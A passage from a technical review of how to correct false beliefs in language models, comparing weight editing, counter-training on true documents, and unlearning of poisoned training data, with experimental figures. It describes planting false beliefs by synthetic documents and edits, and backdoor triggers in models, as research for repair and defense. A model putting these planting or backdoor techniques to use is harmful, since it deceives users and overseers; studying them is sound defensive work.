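| MEMIT | 13.8% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4% | 10.2% | 15.7% |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.0% | 5.1% | 12.4% |

AlphaEdit almost eliminated the old answers when the question used the edited wording, but they kept about half of their probability when the question was reworded. The methods that removed more of the old answers also did more harm to neighbouring facts. All of the methods did poorly on zsRE, where even ZeroUnlearn-GD only reduced the old answers from 33.8% to 25.3%.

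A developer who wants to undo a belief has to meet a stricter standard, which is that the edited model should behave like one that never learned it. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) taught Llama-2-7B facts about invented authors, edited a tenth of them, and compared the result with a reference model that had never seen that tenth. When ROME replaced each answer with the word "dummy", a statistical test found no significant difference between the two models on the forgotten facts (p = 0.121). None of the four unlearning methods they tried passed that test. But the edited model scored only 0.153 on everything else, compared with 0.614 for the reference. When the replacement was a full sentence, ROME damaged the model so badly that it gave no output for many questions. Correcting a false belief could cause the same damage, because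 a correct answer is often a sentence.

In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) tried to remove everything a model knew about a person, such as the actor Jackie Chan. They argue that existing methods calculate each edit separately, so edits about the same person conflict. Their method, CAE, calculates the edits together from about 70 prompts and penalizes conflicts between them. They tested it on Llama-3 8B with RWKU, a benchmark of 100 subjects. The model's score for recalling the target fell from 79.6 to 15.9 with CAE, to 26.6 with MEMIT and to 58.1 with AlphaEdit.

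| Type of question | Before | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Reversed | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Multiple choice | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| In another language | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

After editing with MEMIT, the model still answered almost half of the reversed questions and did slightly better at multiple choice than before, although the targeted knowledge seemed nearly gone when tested only with simple questions. CAE left less of that knowledge behind on every question type, but it reduced recall of neighbouring facts from 90.7 to 72.2, compared with 76.4 for MEMIT and 84.1 for AlphaEdit.

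AlphaEdit performs well in Li's experiment but poorly in this one. It limits its changes so that they don't affect other keys. This may also stop them from affecting the many keys a model uses for a famous person, but neither study tests that explanation.

### Damage from many successive edits

Developers rarely have only one fact to correct, and edits accumulate in the same few layers. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes what happened when researchers repeatedly applied MEMIT to GPT-J, using 2,000 CounterFact facts. The model steadily lost neighbouring facts, then collapsed suddenly at points where the edited layers had moved sharply away from their original weights. It collapsed sooner when edited with ROME.

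AlphaEdit was a response to this problem, and it helps. Fang and colleagues report that after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the score for neighbouring facts still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The proof that protected keys keep their values covers only the sampled keys, so it doesn't protect a neighbouring fact that wasn't sampled and whose key overlaps an edited one.

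Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the method's main results on the original models, then extended the editing to 10,000 facts. Performance held steady up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Heavy editing also lowered scores on general tests of reading and common sense and changed which requests the models refused, so a long series of factual corrections could weaken unrelated safety measures. The method's advantage was uneven across newer model families such as Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Phi-3, which the researchers attribute to assumptions about how a model's layers are built.

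Older methods can fail on newer models too. MEMIT worked for 10,000 facts in GPT-J, but when Verma and colleagues used it to make a batch of English CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in only 5.2% of cases. All these experiments used open-weight models with at most 20 billion weights, far smaller than leading commercial models, so a developer would have to repeat the tests on its own model before relying on any of these methods.

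### When an edit is a good repair

Editing is quick and needs very little data. Lin and colleagues edited ten facts in a 3-billion-weight model in about two and a half minutes and a thousand facts in under four hours, using less than 18 gigabytes of memory. Synthetic document finetuning needs thousands of documents for one claim. An edit mainly needs the true answer, which a developer repairing a known error usually has.

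Editing in a true answer may also work better than editing in a false one, as most of these experiments did. Like a true correction in the prompt, an edit that restores 350°F fits what the model has learned from other recipes, so the model may already have learned some of what follows from it. This is an inference, since none of these studies first trained a false belief into a model and then edited the truth back in.

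Weight editing best suits errors confined to a single statement with few consequences, such as a closed helpline's phone number or the name of a minister. It also suits falsehoods that an attacker planted by editing, the method Han, Nebelung and colleagues used to insert false biomedical facts. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one pattern that ROME leaves in a matrix can help identify the edited layer. If the developer still has the original weights, subtracting them from the edited weights gives the attacker's change exactly, and the developer can remove it without knowing the right answer.

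A belief that a model learned from thousands of varied documents is a much worse candidate for editing, because the model uses it in many other tasks. An edit that changes the answer to one question and its closest rephrasings would leave the model still using the false belief in most of those tasks. The edit could also make the error harder to find, because the question that first exposed it would now get the right answer.

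## Training the model on the truth

An edit often corrects one answer but misses other uses of the same belief. In counter-training, the developer tries to correct them all together by training the model further on many documents that take the true claim for granted, so that it uses 350°F in every answer where it wrongly used 450°F.

The best argument for training on the truth is that it supplies the right answer along with its context. A document about a bakery can explain that a cake baked at 350°F sets in the middle before its edges burn, and can also mention baking times and how long the ovens last. An edit supplies only the answer, and unlearning supplies neither. The main worry is that the model may keep the false claim and learn the true one as a competing claim.

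### From a true account to a trained model

The developer uses synthetic document finetuning, the method Slocum and colleagues used to plant falsehoods, but with a true claim. The developer first writes several paragraphs about the facts, covering everything that testers found the model got wrong. These paragraphs should also include the cases where the false figure is right, such as pizza.

A second language model turns this account into recipes, oven manuals and other documents, then revises them. In Slocum's experiments, one round of revision strengthened belief, but a second round made no difference or weakened it slightly.

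The developer then mixes in ordinary text, which keeps cakes out of unrelated answers and protects what the model already knows. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models finetuned on facts about new people lost much of their earlier knowledge in the first few hundred steps, before they had learned much about those people. Including some of the old material in the new training partly prevented the loss. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, when it was trained on documents that stated new facts. The model's recall of old facts later recovered when the new facts were about invented individuals, but not when they were of the other kind tested.

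Because recall can fall and then recover, the developer should save several versions during training and test each one on direct questions, practical tasks and unrelated facts. For comparison, the developer can give a second copy of the faulty model the same amount of training on text that never mentions cakes. Without that copy, the developer cannot tell whether a change came from the correction or from extra training of any kind.

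### Questions, paraphrases, documents and preferences

The easiest training material to produce is a single statement repeated many times. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) compared this with varied examples by teaching invented facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. One invented fact was that a certain metal melts when cooled below −10°C. Some models trained on the same statement in two fixed formats, while others trained on 24 different examples, which included rewordings, questions with answers, scenarios showing the fact's consequences, and contrasts with the ordinary rule.

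The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a vessel made of the metal would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They gave each answer a strict grade for reaching the right conclusion and a lenient grade for mentioning the fact. Models trained on repeated statements scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher on the lenient grade than on the strict one, so they could often recite a fact without using it correctly. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 or 4 points. Even 24 prompts that only asked for the fact in different ways reduced the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4.

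Variety also matters when a developer has several errors to correct. After learning twenty facts one after another, models trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. A separate test showed that the later training caused the difference. When models learned ten further facts from repeated statements, they answered 8% or 9% of questions about the original fact correctly, however they had learned it. When they learned the ten from varied examples, they answered 44% or 48% correctly. A developer who corrects oven temperatures with varied examples could therefore lose those corrections by later training the model on repeated statements of dates.

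Full documents offer more variety than short questions and answers. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) found that generated questions and paraphrases resembled one another much more than its long documents did. It suggests that a generated question may only help if it matches the one a user asks, whereas long documents cover more of the source. In Slocum's experiments, documents also worked better than plain explanatory text with the same total number of tokens.

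Synthetic chats instilled beliefs about as well as documents did when the model learned to predict both the user's words and the assistant's. Training only on the assistant's words, as is usual, produced weaker belief. Slocum and colleagues also used chats to plant claims in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which they could not train on plain documents. A customer whose supplier sells finetuning could therefore try counter-training without access to the weights.

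Training on conversations may change a model's behaviour more than training on documents does. In one experiment summarized in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on documents about subjects such as factory farming changed a model's answers to direct questions but not its behaviour in other tasks. In another, training on liberal or conservative conversations also changed behaviour in a different task, a test of gender bias. But the two experiments differed in subject as well as format, so they are weak evidence that the format made the difference.

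Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. For the cake model, "350" would be the better answer and "450" the worse. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), increases

log [p_new(350) / p_old(350)] − log [p_new(450) / p_old(450)]

where p_old is the probability before training and p_new the probability after it. Suppose the faulty model starts at 0.10 for "350" and 0.80 for "450". If training moves these to 0.30 and 0.40, the expression equals about 1.8. If both fall to 0.05, it equals about 2.1, which counts as a better result even though the model now hardly ever gives either figure. Preference training has the advantage of pushing directly against the old answer, but the developer has to check that the right answer is becoming more probable and not just falling more slowly.

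### How to word the documents

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of a document make a model believe it. They planted claims, mostly in models that had learned the opposite, so applying their results to corrections is an inference.

Making the training documents consistent or more direct strengthened the model's belief substantially, while making them realistic helped much less. The original documents contradicted the intended account in places, supported it vaguely and contained blanks such as "[Name Here]". Documents meant to correct a false belief about the baking temperature for cakes should therefore each state the correct temperature plainly, and none should include a recipe with a different one, such as 400°F.

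The documents' apparent authority made little difference to belief, which was about equally strong whether they named well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, especially one that used technical text, but it also made the documents more generic. Mixing home recipes with professional manuals would avoid relying on either style.

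The number of different documents mattered more for implausible claims. With the total amount of training held constant, repeating a much smaller set of documents did not weaken belief in plausible claims. For one implausible claim, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%. Whether 350°F counts as plausible depends on what the faulty model has learned, so the developer should measure the probability the model assigns to the true answer before deciding how many documents to write.

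Warnings that a document was false weakened models' belief only in the most implausible claims. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. When asked directly, the models recognized that the documents were unreliable, but they still came to believe the more plausible claims after training on them.

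Documents that state the true figure throughout are therefore a safer correction than old recipes with "this temperature is wrong" added at the top. The experiments do not show whether one sentence denying the false figure does harm in an otherwise correct document. O'Neill's varied examples included contrasts with the ordinary rule, but the researchers did not test those contrasts separately.

When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats whose system prompt called the claims false and told it to act as if they were true, it did not believe the claims once the prompt was removed. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Training examples that begin "For this exercise, assume cakes bake at 350°F" might fail to correct a false belief for the same reason.

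The documents also have to correct the right part of the claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a small model on passages about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had charged 24 people over fires they allegedly lit deliberately, but misleading Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages said "arrests for arson", the model asserted such arrests in 58% of its answers even if the passages gave the correct number, 24, so correcting only the number would have left the main falsehood in place. When the passages referred to charges instead, the model never asserted arrests for arson, whichever number the passages gave.

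### Planting a belief and then reversing it

Tian and Rizoiu also planted false beliefs and then reversed them. They taught false capitals for eleven countries to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and repeated this twice with other countries. In the first version, false statements replaced all the true statements about those countries. They gave a matched clean model the same training with the true capitals.

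Both models then went through 2,048 further training steps, or about 2.1 million tokens. One copy of each model trained on true statements about the countries, and another trained on text that did not mention those countries.

The researchers tested direct answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the true and false capitals in five wordings. They also had the model play a game with eight city cards, in which it answered seven true-or-false questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the card that best fitted the answers, and could find the right card even if one answer was wrong. Random guessing would find the right card 12.5% of the time.

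After the correction, the models with planted beliefs preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But they found the right card only 10.8% of the time, compared with 88.4% for clean models given the same correction.

The corrected models picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the false belief was not simply surviving in the game. After training on the false capitals but before the correction, the same models still found the right card 81% to 94% of the time. After the correction, they answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was correct. Correction after poisoning seems to have damaged their ability to answer this kind of question.

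The cause is unclear. In this experiment, each country's false capital was the true capital of another country in the set, so the correction had to reverse eleven swaps at once. That might have confused the models more than correcting a single oven temperature would, but the researchers have not yet tested other sets of false capitals.

Correction worked much better when the original training data had contained both true and false statements, as real training data usually do. The data had 465 true statements and 1,000 false ones about each country. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 163 of 165 comparisons, and their accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Some runs did better than clean models given the same training, and others did worse.

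In the same experiment, training that only left out the false statements increased the number of prompts that produced a false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165. Cleaning the data for the next round of training without adding anything about the true capital is therefore unlikely to make the error fade.

The researchers also corrected two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, once each. Both wrote the true statement in all 12 tests, and neither gave a false answer to 48 factual questions after another 512,000 tokens of training on other subjects. But the corrected Llama gave no valid answer in 768 attempts at a separate decision task. Models that had never learned the falsehoods failed in similar ways, so the narrow training probably caused these failures.

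These experiments show that counter-training can restore direct answers, but they are too small to show how often it harms other abilities. The result about the card game comes from three runs of one small model. The researchers planned nine combinations of models and facts, but in six the models could not play the game well enough to begin with. In two of the other three, some of the clean models also played badly after correction.

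### Whether the old belief stays

The second experiment gives some support to the objection that counter-training adds a competing belief. On direct questions, the corrected models preferred the true capital by a median of 4.5 to 5.1 units on the log scale, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 for clean models given the same correction. The false capital was also easier to bring back in the corrected models. When the researchers told them to use it in the game, they picked it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean models.

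A model can also keep giving old answers after it is finetuned on updates to ordinary facts. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) found that Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, after finetuning with LoRA, still gave the outdated answer to 9.8% of reworded questions from CounterFact and 6.8% from zsRE. A method designed to resolve conflicts between the old and new facts reduced these rates to 1.3% and 2.2%. Some of the leftover belief may therefore be an avoidable result of the training method.

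A model can also stop giving an answer without losing every trace of it. O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which models trained on repeated statements later failed every question about a fact. In the median case, the statement of the fact kept 69% of the log probability it had gained when the model learned it. The models forgot these facts while learning unrelated ones, so the result does not directly measure what remains after training that contradicts a fact.

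### Effects on neighbouring and unrelated beliefs

Probes of two Llama 3 models suggest that how far a change in one belief spreads to related ones depends on the model. Both models were trained on false documents about cakes. In the model with 3 billion weights, the probability of the planted claim rose by 0.53, from 0.27, and the probability of related claims rose by 0.27. In the model with 8 billion weights, the probability of the planted claim rose by 0.38, but the probability of related claims hardly changed. The training also changed how the smaller model assessed unrelated statements, while the larger model's assessments of them stayed mostly the same.

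Each group contained only twenty statements, but the difference is a good reason to include related facts in the correction rather than rely on the model to infer them.

The same training made plainly true and plainly false statements harder to tell apart inside the models. In the larger model, the gap between the average probabilities for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the planted claim. The falsehoods may have caused this drop, since training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap nearly unchanged. But training on a set of mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so an unusual kind of text can have a similar effect without being false.

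Training on synthetic documents can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing odd behaviours in AI models, then asked it whether various people and companies were real. On average, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1% before training. Its preferences between unrelated things also became less definite.

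Nutter and colleagues reduced this damage by training the pretrained version of the model, before it had learned to act as an assistant, and then adding the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. The probability the assistant gave to Harry Potter being real then rose only to 25%. In a test with five false facts, this method planted the claims somewhat less strongly (82 against 93 on a 100-point scale) but avoided 73% of the damage to beliefs about made-up entities. A developer could correct a false belief the same way and add the change to later versions of the assistant without repeating the training.

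### What true targets avoid and what remains

Training on invented answers can also push a model's weights in conflicting directions. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attempts to make models forget real people by teaching them false biographies. One passage might give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as London. A passage's gradient determines how training on it changes the weights, and two passages conflict when their gradients point in partly opposite directions. Nearly half the pairs of invented passages conflicted, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true ones.

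The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Good unlearning would lower the score for the target people while leaving the score for unrelated knowledge unchanged. The last column shows how well the model avoided fabrication on HaluEval, a separate benchmark.

| Training | Target people | Unrelated knowledge | Avoiding fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Making true passages less probable | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
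| Refusals | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Invented passages | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| DPO with invented answers | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| AltPO, another preference method | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

All three methods that taught invented answers damaged unrelated knowledge more and produced more fabrication than the other two methods. The score for refusals is probably high because the model declines to answer more often. The contrast was weaker in a second model, Mistral-7B, where training on invented passages lowered the score for avoiding fabrication from 0.82 to 0.71 and preference training on refusals lowered it to 0.72.

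Ye and colleagues wrote all the passages about a person from one consistent false biography, which removed the conflicts that had caused opposing gradients. The model then forgot the target people more thoroughly, with a score of 0.38 instead of 0.49, but its score for unrelated knowledge stayed at about 0.57, so most of the damage remained.

Training on true statements should avoid some of these harms, because true statements about cakes don't contradict each other and training on them doesn't reward the model for making things up. But a model that represents 450°F as the right temperature for baking cakes may at first process the correction as false, so training could still do some of the same harm until the model's belief changes.

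Much of the general loss seems to come from narrow training of any kind. When Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on false capitals, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.4 points. The score of a matched model trained on the true capitals fell by only 0.3 points less. Training on false statements about the spleen lowered the score by 8.0 points, which differed from the effect of true training by 0.2 points. Ye and colleagues compared invented answers with suppression and refusal, but not with equal training on true biographies, so their table doesn't show how much of the loss came from the falsehoods and how much from the training itself.

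A developer can limit that remaining drawback by using real documents where they exist. Thousands of cookbooks give the right temperature for a cake, in varied language and without citing invented experts. But for a rarely prescribed drug, the only reliable source may be a single official label, and every synthetic document would depend on it. If the developer misread the label, counter-training would teach the model a plausible but wrong dose, using the method that makes false beliefs hardest to remove.

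## Removing the effect of the bad data

Counter-training corrects only the claims that the developer knows are wrong. To undo everything that a set of bad documents taught the model, the developer has to identify those documents and then remove their effect.

### Finding the documents

The easiest way to find the documents behind a false belief is to search the training data for the claim. If a model believes that cakes should be baked at 450°F, the developer could look for pages that mention cakes close to "450", "230°C" or "gas mark 8". The search would also return pizza recipes and pages that warn against baking cakes at 450°F, so a person or another model has to read the results. It would miss a maintenance guide that assumes very hot ovens without mentioning cakes. An embedding search can find paraphrases, but it ranks recipes with the right temperature as highly as those with the wrong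 one.

Search results also show where each page came from. If forty bad recipes come from three websites, the developer can treat everything else from those sites as suspect. The developer also needs to check reports from outsiders. *SoK* warns that someone could deliberately submit harmful material as data to unlearn. For example, a rival could report accurate recipes as false.

Developers can also inspect a random sample of the data, which works for common errors but not for rare ones. If one document in a million is bad, a random sample of 100,000 will contain no bad documents about nine times out of ten.

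Influence estimates work back from the wrong answer to the documents most responsible for it. The usual score for one training document is

influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

L is the loss, the negative log probability that the model assigns to a text. ∇L is its gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the change in the loss for a slight change in that weight. H, the Hessian, describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Multiplying by the inverse of H reduces the contribution of weight changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. A positive score means that training on the document made the answer more probable, though some papers reverse the sign.

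Suppose a model has two weights and H is the identity matrix. If the gradient for "450" is (2, 1) and the gradient for a bad recipe is (1, 1), the recipe scores 3. A pizza recipe with the gradient (1, −2) scores 0, so it had no effect on the answer about cakes.

The full calculation is impractical for a large model. With 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, and the developer would also need a gradient of 8 billion numbers for every training document. *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses a faster approximation, but applies it only to a small set of known bad examples and about three times as many good ones. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of examples, so 100 bad examples and 300 good ones require 160,000 comparisons.

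Approximate scores can also point to the wrong documents. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that a leading approximation identified only a few of the poisoned images in a training set and wrongly flagged many clean ones. Their method, Delta-Influence, starts from a single image that the model misclassifies because of the poison. It repeatedly gives that image a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and recalculates every training image's influence score. These changes break the link between that image and the poisoned training images, so the poisoned images' scores fall each time, while the scores of clean images show no clear trend. The method flags a training image if its score falls sharply under nearly all the changes.

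Across three kinds of attack on image classifiers, removing the images that Delta-Influence flagged worked better than removing those flagged by five other detection methods. Li and colleagues did not test a version for text, but one could compare a document's influence on "450" with its influence on a random temperature, using several wordings of the question.

### When some of the bad data stays hidden

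In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) study how to repair a model when the developer has found only part of the bad data. They measure accuracy on the kind of input that the bad data affected and on everything else. Such a repair should make the model better, whereas removing private but accurate data tends to make it worse.

One study tested image classifiers on two kinds of bad data. To create a backdoor, the researchers added a patch of white pixels to the corner of 500 images, 1% of the training set, and gave them all the same wrong label. The trained model then gave that label to any image with the patch. To create a label swap, they exchanged the labels of half the cat images and half the dog images, 10% of the training set.

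Retraining from scratch without the identified images did not remove the backdoor, even when the developer had found 80% of the poisoned images. The 100 that remained, 0.2% of the training data, were enough for the model to learn the backdoor again. In the label-swap test, however, retraining improved the model steadily as the developer found more of the mislabelled images.

The belief about cakes is probably more like the label swap than the backdoor, because ordinary recipes contradict 450°F. Nothing in the remaining data contradicts the backdoor, since no clean image contains the white patch. If the training data contain 1,000 false documents and 500 true ones, removing 80% of the false ones leaves 200, which is 29% of the remaining documents. A model retrained on that mixture should usually answer 350°F. If the data contain no accurate documents about a rare drug, the model could learn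 the dose only from the false documents that were missed, and retraining might teach the wrong dose again.

One method did remove the backdoor after the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned images. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) does no further training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the bad examples and to the data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the bad ones:

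new weight = β × old weight, if F_bad > αF_all

β = min(λF_all / F_bad, 1)

F_bad and F_all estimate how important a weight is to the bad examples and to all the data. α sets how large F_bad must be relative to F_all for the weight to shrink, and λ sets how far it shrinks. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with F_bad = 50 and F_all = 2 shrinks to 4% of its old value.

SSD failed completely on the label swap, and in the backdoor test on the same dataset it reduced accuracy on other images by 8.9 percentage points on average. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights mattered far more than the rest to the backdoor, with importance ratios as high as 800. For the label swap, no ratio reached 200, which suggests that the confusion was spread over many weights. A belief learned from thousands of varied documents may be similarly spread out, which would make SSD a poor choice for removing it.

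In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) made SSD less destructive by using importance estimates with fewer extreme values. They also searched for the best settings by tracking how accuracy fell on the known poison. On average, across different amounts of poison and different shares of it found, their method restored the right label for 93.7% of the poisoned images, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. The average loss of accuracy was 1.4%, compared with 5.7% for SSD.

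Other methods need less of the original data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves the total gradient for all the data at the end of training. The developer can later subtract the gradient for the data being kept, which leaves the gradient for the unwanted data. The method takes one step away from the unwanted data, resets the weights most closely tied to that data, and finetunes the model on the data being kept. It corrected backdoored image classifiers when the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned data.

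A company that has a model's weights but not its training data could try the method in *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025), which substitutes a small set of similar bad examples for the missing data. If the model had learned the wrong temperature for baking cakes, the company could write recipes with that temperature, train a copy of the model on them, and subtract the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Adding or subtracting weight changes in this way is called task arithmetic. The method nearly eliminated backdoors and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels.

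Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of labels, but Zhao and colleagues provide some for language models. They poisoned about 10% of an instruction dataset with examples that paired a trigger phrase with fluent nonsense, such as that people can acquire Bitcoin only by telepathy. They then trained Llama-3-8B away from a small sample of these answers and towards good ones. They used influence scores to weight each example, giving less weight to bad examples closely linked to good behaviour.

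Triggers produced the nonsense less often after this treatment than after plain gradient ascent or two other methods. The treatment was also 77 times faster than repeating the finetuning on clean data. But that finetuning trained only a small set of added weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about correcting an error from pretraining. The main test also involved a trigger, whereas the cake model gives the wrong temperature to anyone who asks.

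### Retraining and its approximations

In exact retraining, the developer deletes the bad documents, resets the weights to random values and repeats all of the training. Only this removal method can be expected to produce "350", because the model learns it from the recipes that remain.

Some developers could reduce the amount of retraining by dividing the data into parts in advance and training a separate model on each. They would then need to retrain only the models trained on a bad document. Goel and colleagues note that this advantage shrinks quickly as the number of documents to delete grows. A thousand bad recipes scattered at random would probably affect every part.

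Approximate methods start from the faulty model. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, and usually adds a term that protects the retain set:

loss = −L_forget + L_retain

Minimizing this loss makes the bad documents less probable and the good ones more probable. The first term has no lower bound. Each time the probability of "450" falls tenfold, the loss falls by another 2.3, so training keeps lowering that probability long after the model has stopped giving that answer. The retain term can keep "450" probable for pizza if the retain set includes pizza recipes.

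Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, write its loss as

loss = −(2/β) log σ(−βr)

r = log p_new(bad answer) − log p_old(bad answer)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gradient is 2σ(βr) times that of gradient ascent. At the start, r is 0 and the multiplier is 1. With β = 1, the multiplier is about 0.18 when the probability of "450" has fallen from 0.80 to 0.08, and 0.002 when it has fallen to 0.0008. Training therefore almost stops once the bad answer is rare, which makes it less likely to wreck the model.

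Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which researchers developed to remove hazardous knowledge, changes the model's internal activity instead of the probabilities of its answers:

loss = ‖h(forget text) − cu‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

h is the activity at one chosen layer, and h₀ is the activity at that layer in the original model. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, c sets how far to push, and α sets how strongly to protect other text. In the cake model, words about hot ovens and sponge cake would produce meaningless activity at that layer, and the later layers would have to answer from it. The model might give no temperature at all, or write nonsense. Correct cake recipes need to be in the retain set, or RMU may scramble the whole subject.

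None of the three methods includes the right answer in its forgetting term. If ascent lowers the probability of "450" from 0.80 to 0.02, the other answers share the remaining 0.98. If their relative proportions stay the same, a model that had given the correct answer, "350", a probability of 0.10 would now choose it 49% of the time. But a model that had given "425" a probability of 0.15 and "350" only 0.02 would now say "425" about 74% of the time. The developer can add accurate recipes to the retain set, but then the model is learning "350" from counter-training rather than from the forgetting term.

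Moving a model away from a wrong answer is enough to correct it only when there are two possible answers. Goel and colleagues saw this with a classifier that labels scans of lymph nodes as containing cancer or not. One unlearning method that had struggled elsewhere did well on this task when little of the poisoned data had been identified, because rejecting the wrong label left only the right one.

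Lowering the probability of particular words can also disrupt the words that follow. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of training because it makes answers less fluent and coherent. They instead finetune the model on newly written material, an approach close to counter-training.

### Eight algorithms given all the poison

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested whether approximate methods would work if the developer found every bad example. They gave eight algorithms the complete set of poisoned examples and allowed each one up to 10% of the computing used in the original training.

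For the image task, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 network on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 to sort pictures into ten classes. For the language task, they finetuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, on 25,000 film reviews to decide whether reviews were positive or negative. In the main tests, they poisoned 1.5% of the data.

They used four kinds of poison:

- Targeted poison makes small changes to training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image.
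- Backdoor poison alters reviews that contain a trigger word, such as "Disney", so that the model gives a wrong verdict whenever the word appears.
- Indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy on all images.
- Gaussian poison adds random noise that does little harm but leaves a trace that the researchers can measure.

The table shows what the algorithms do and how well they worked against the largest amount of indiscriminate poison, 1,250 images. The poisoned model classified 69.6% of test images correctly, and a model retrained without the poison classified 89.2% correctly.

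| Algorithm | What it does | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same with random noise in each step | 10% |
| Gradient ascent | Trains away from the poison | 10% |
| NegGrad+ | Combines ascent on the poison with descent on the clean data | 10% |
| CFk | Continues training only the last few layers | 63.8% |
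| EUk | Resets the last few layers and trains them again | 43.3% |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy to differ from the original on the poison and match it elsewhere | 84.2% |
| SSD | Shrinks the weights most important to the poison | Not reported |

Random guessing among ten classes would achieve 10% accuracy. Training only the last layers also left the model worse than the poison had. By these figures, SCRUB recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poison, although Pawelczyk and colleagues write that it failed completely against it.

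The Gaussian poison gave them a way to detect effects that don't show up in a model's answers. For each poisoned example, they added a noise vector ξ to the input x, drawing each of its entries from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε, and kept a record of it. After training, they calculated

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean input x. It shows which small changes to the input would affect the model most. If the model never trained on that noise, g and ξ are unrelated, and I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it did train on the noise, g tends to line up slightly with ξ, and the mean rises above 0.

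The researchers then set a threshold that only 1% of unused noise vectors would exceed and measured what share of the vectors used in the poisoning exceeded it. After perfect unlearning, that share would also be 1%. If the mean score had risen to 0.3, it would be about 2.1%. A shift of 0.3 would be unmistakable in the average score of 750 poisoned images, which has a standard error of only about 0.04.

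A common alternative is the membership test, which uses low loss on an example as evidence that the model trained on it. Most of the eight algorithms looked successful by this test, while the Gaussian measure showed that none had fully removed the poison. More sensitive membership tests exist, but they require training hundreds of extra models, whereas the Gaussian measure needs only one. However, developers have to add the noise before training, so they can use the measure to evaluate an unlearning algorithm but not to find traces of an accidental error.

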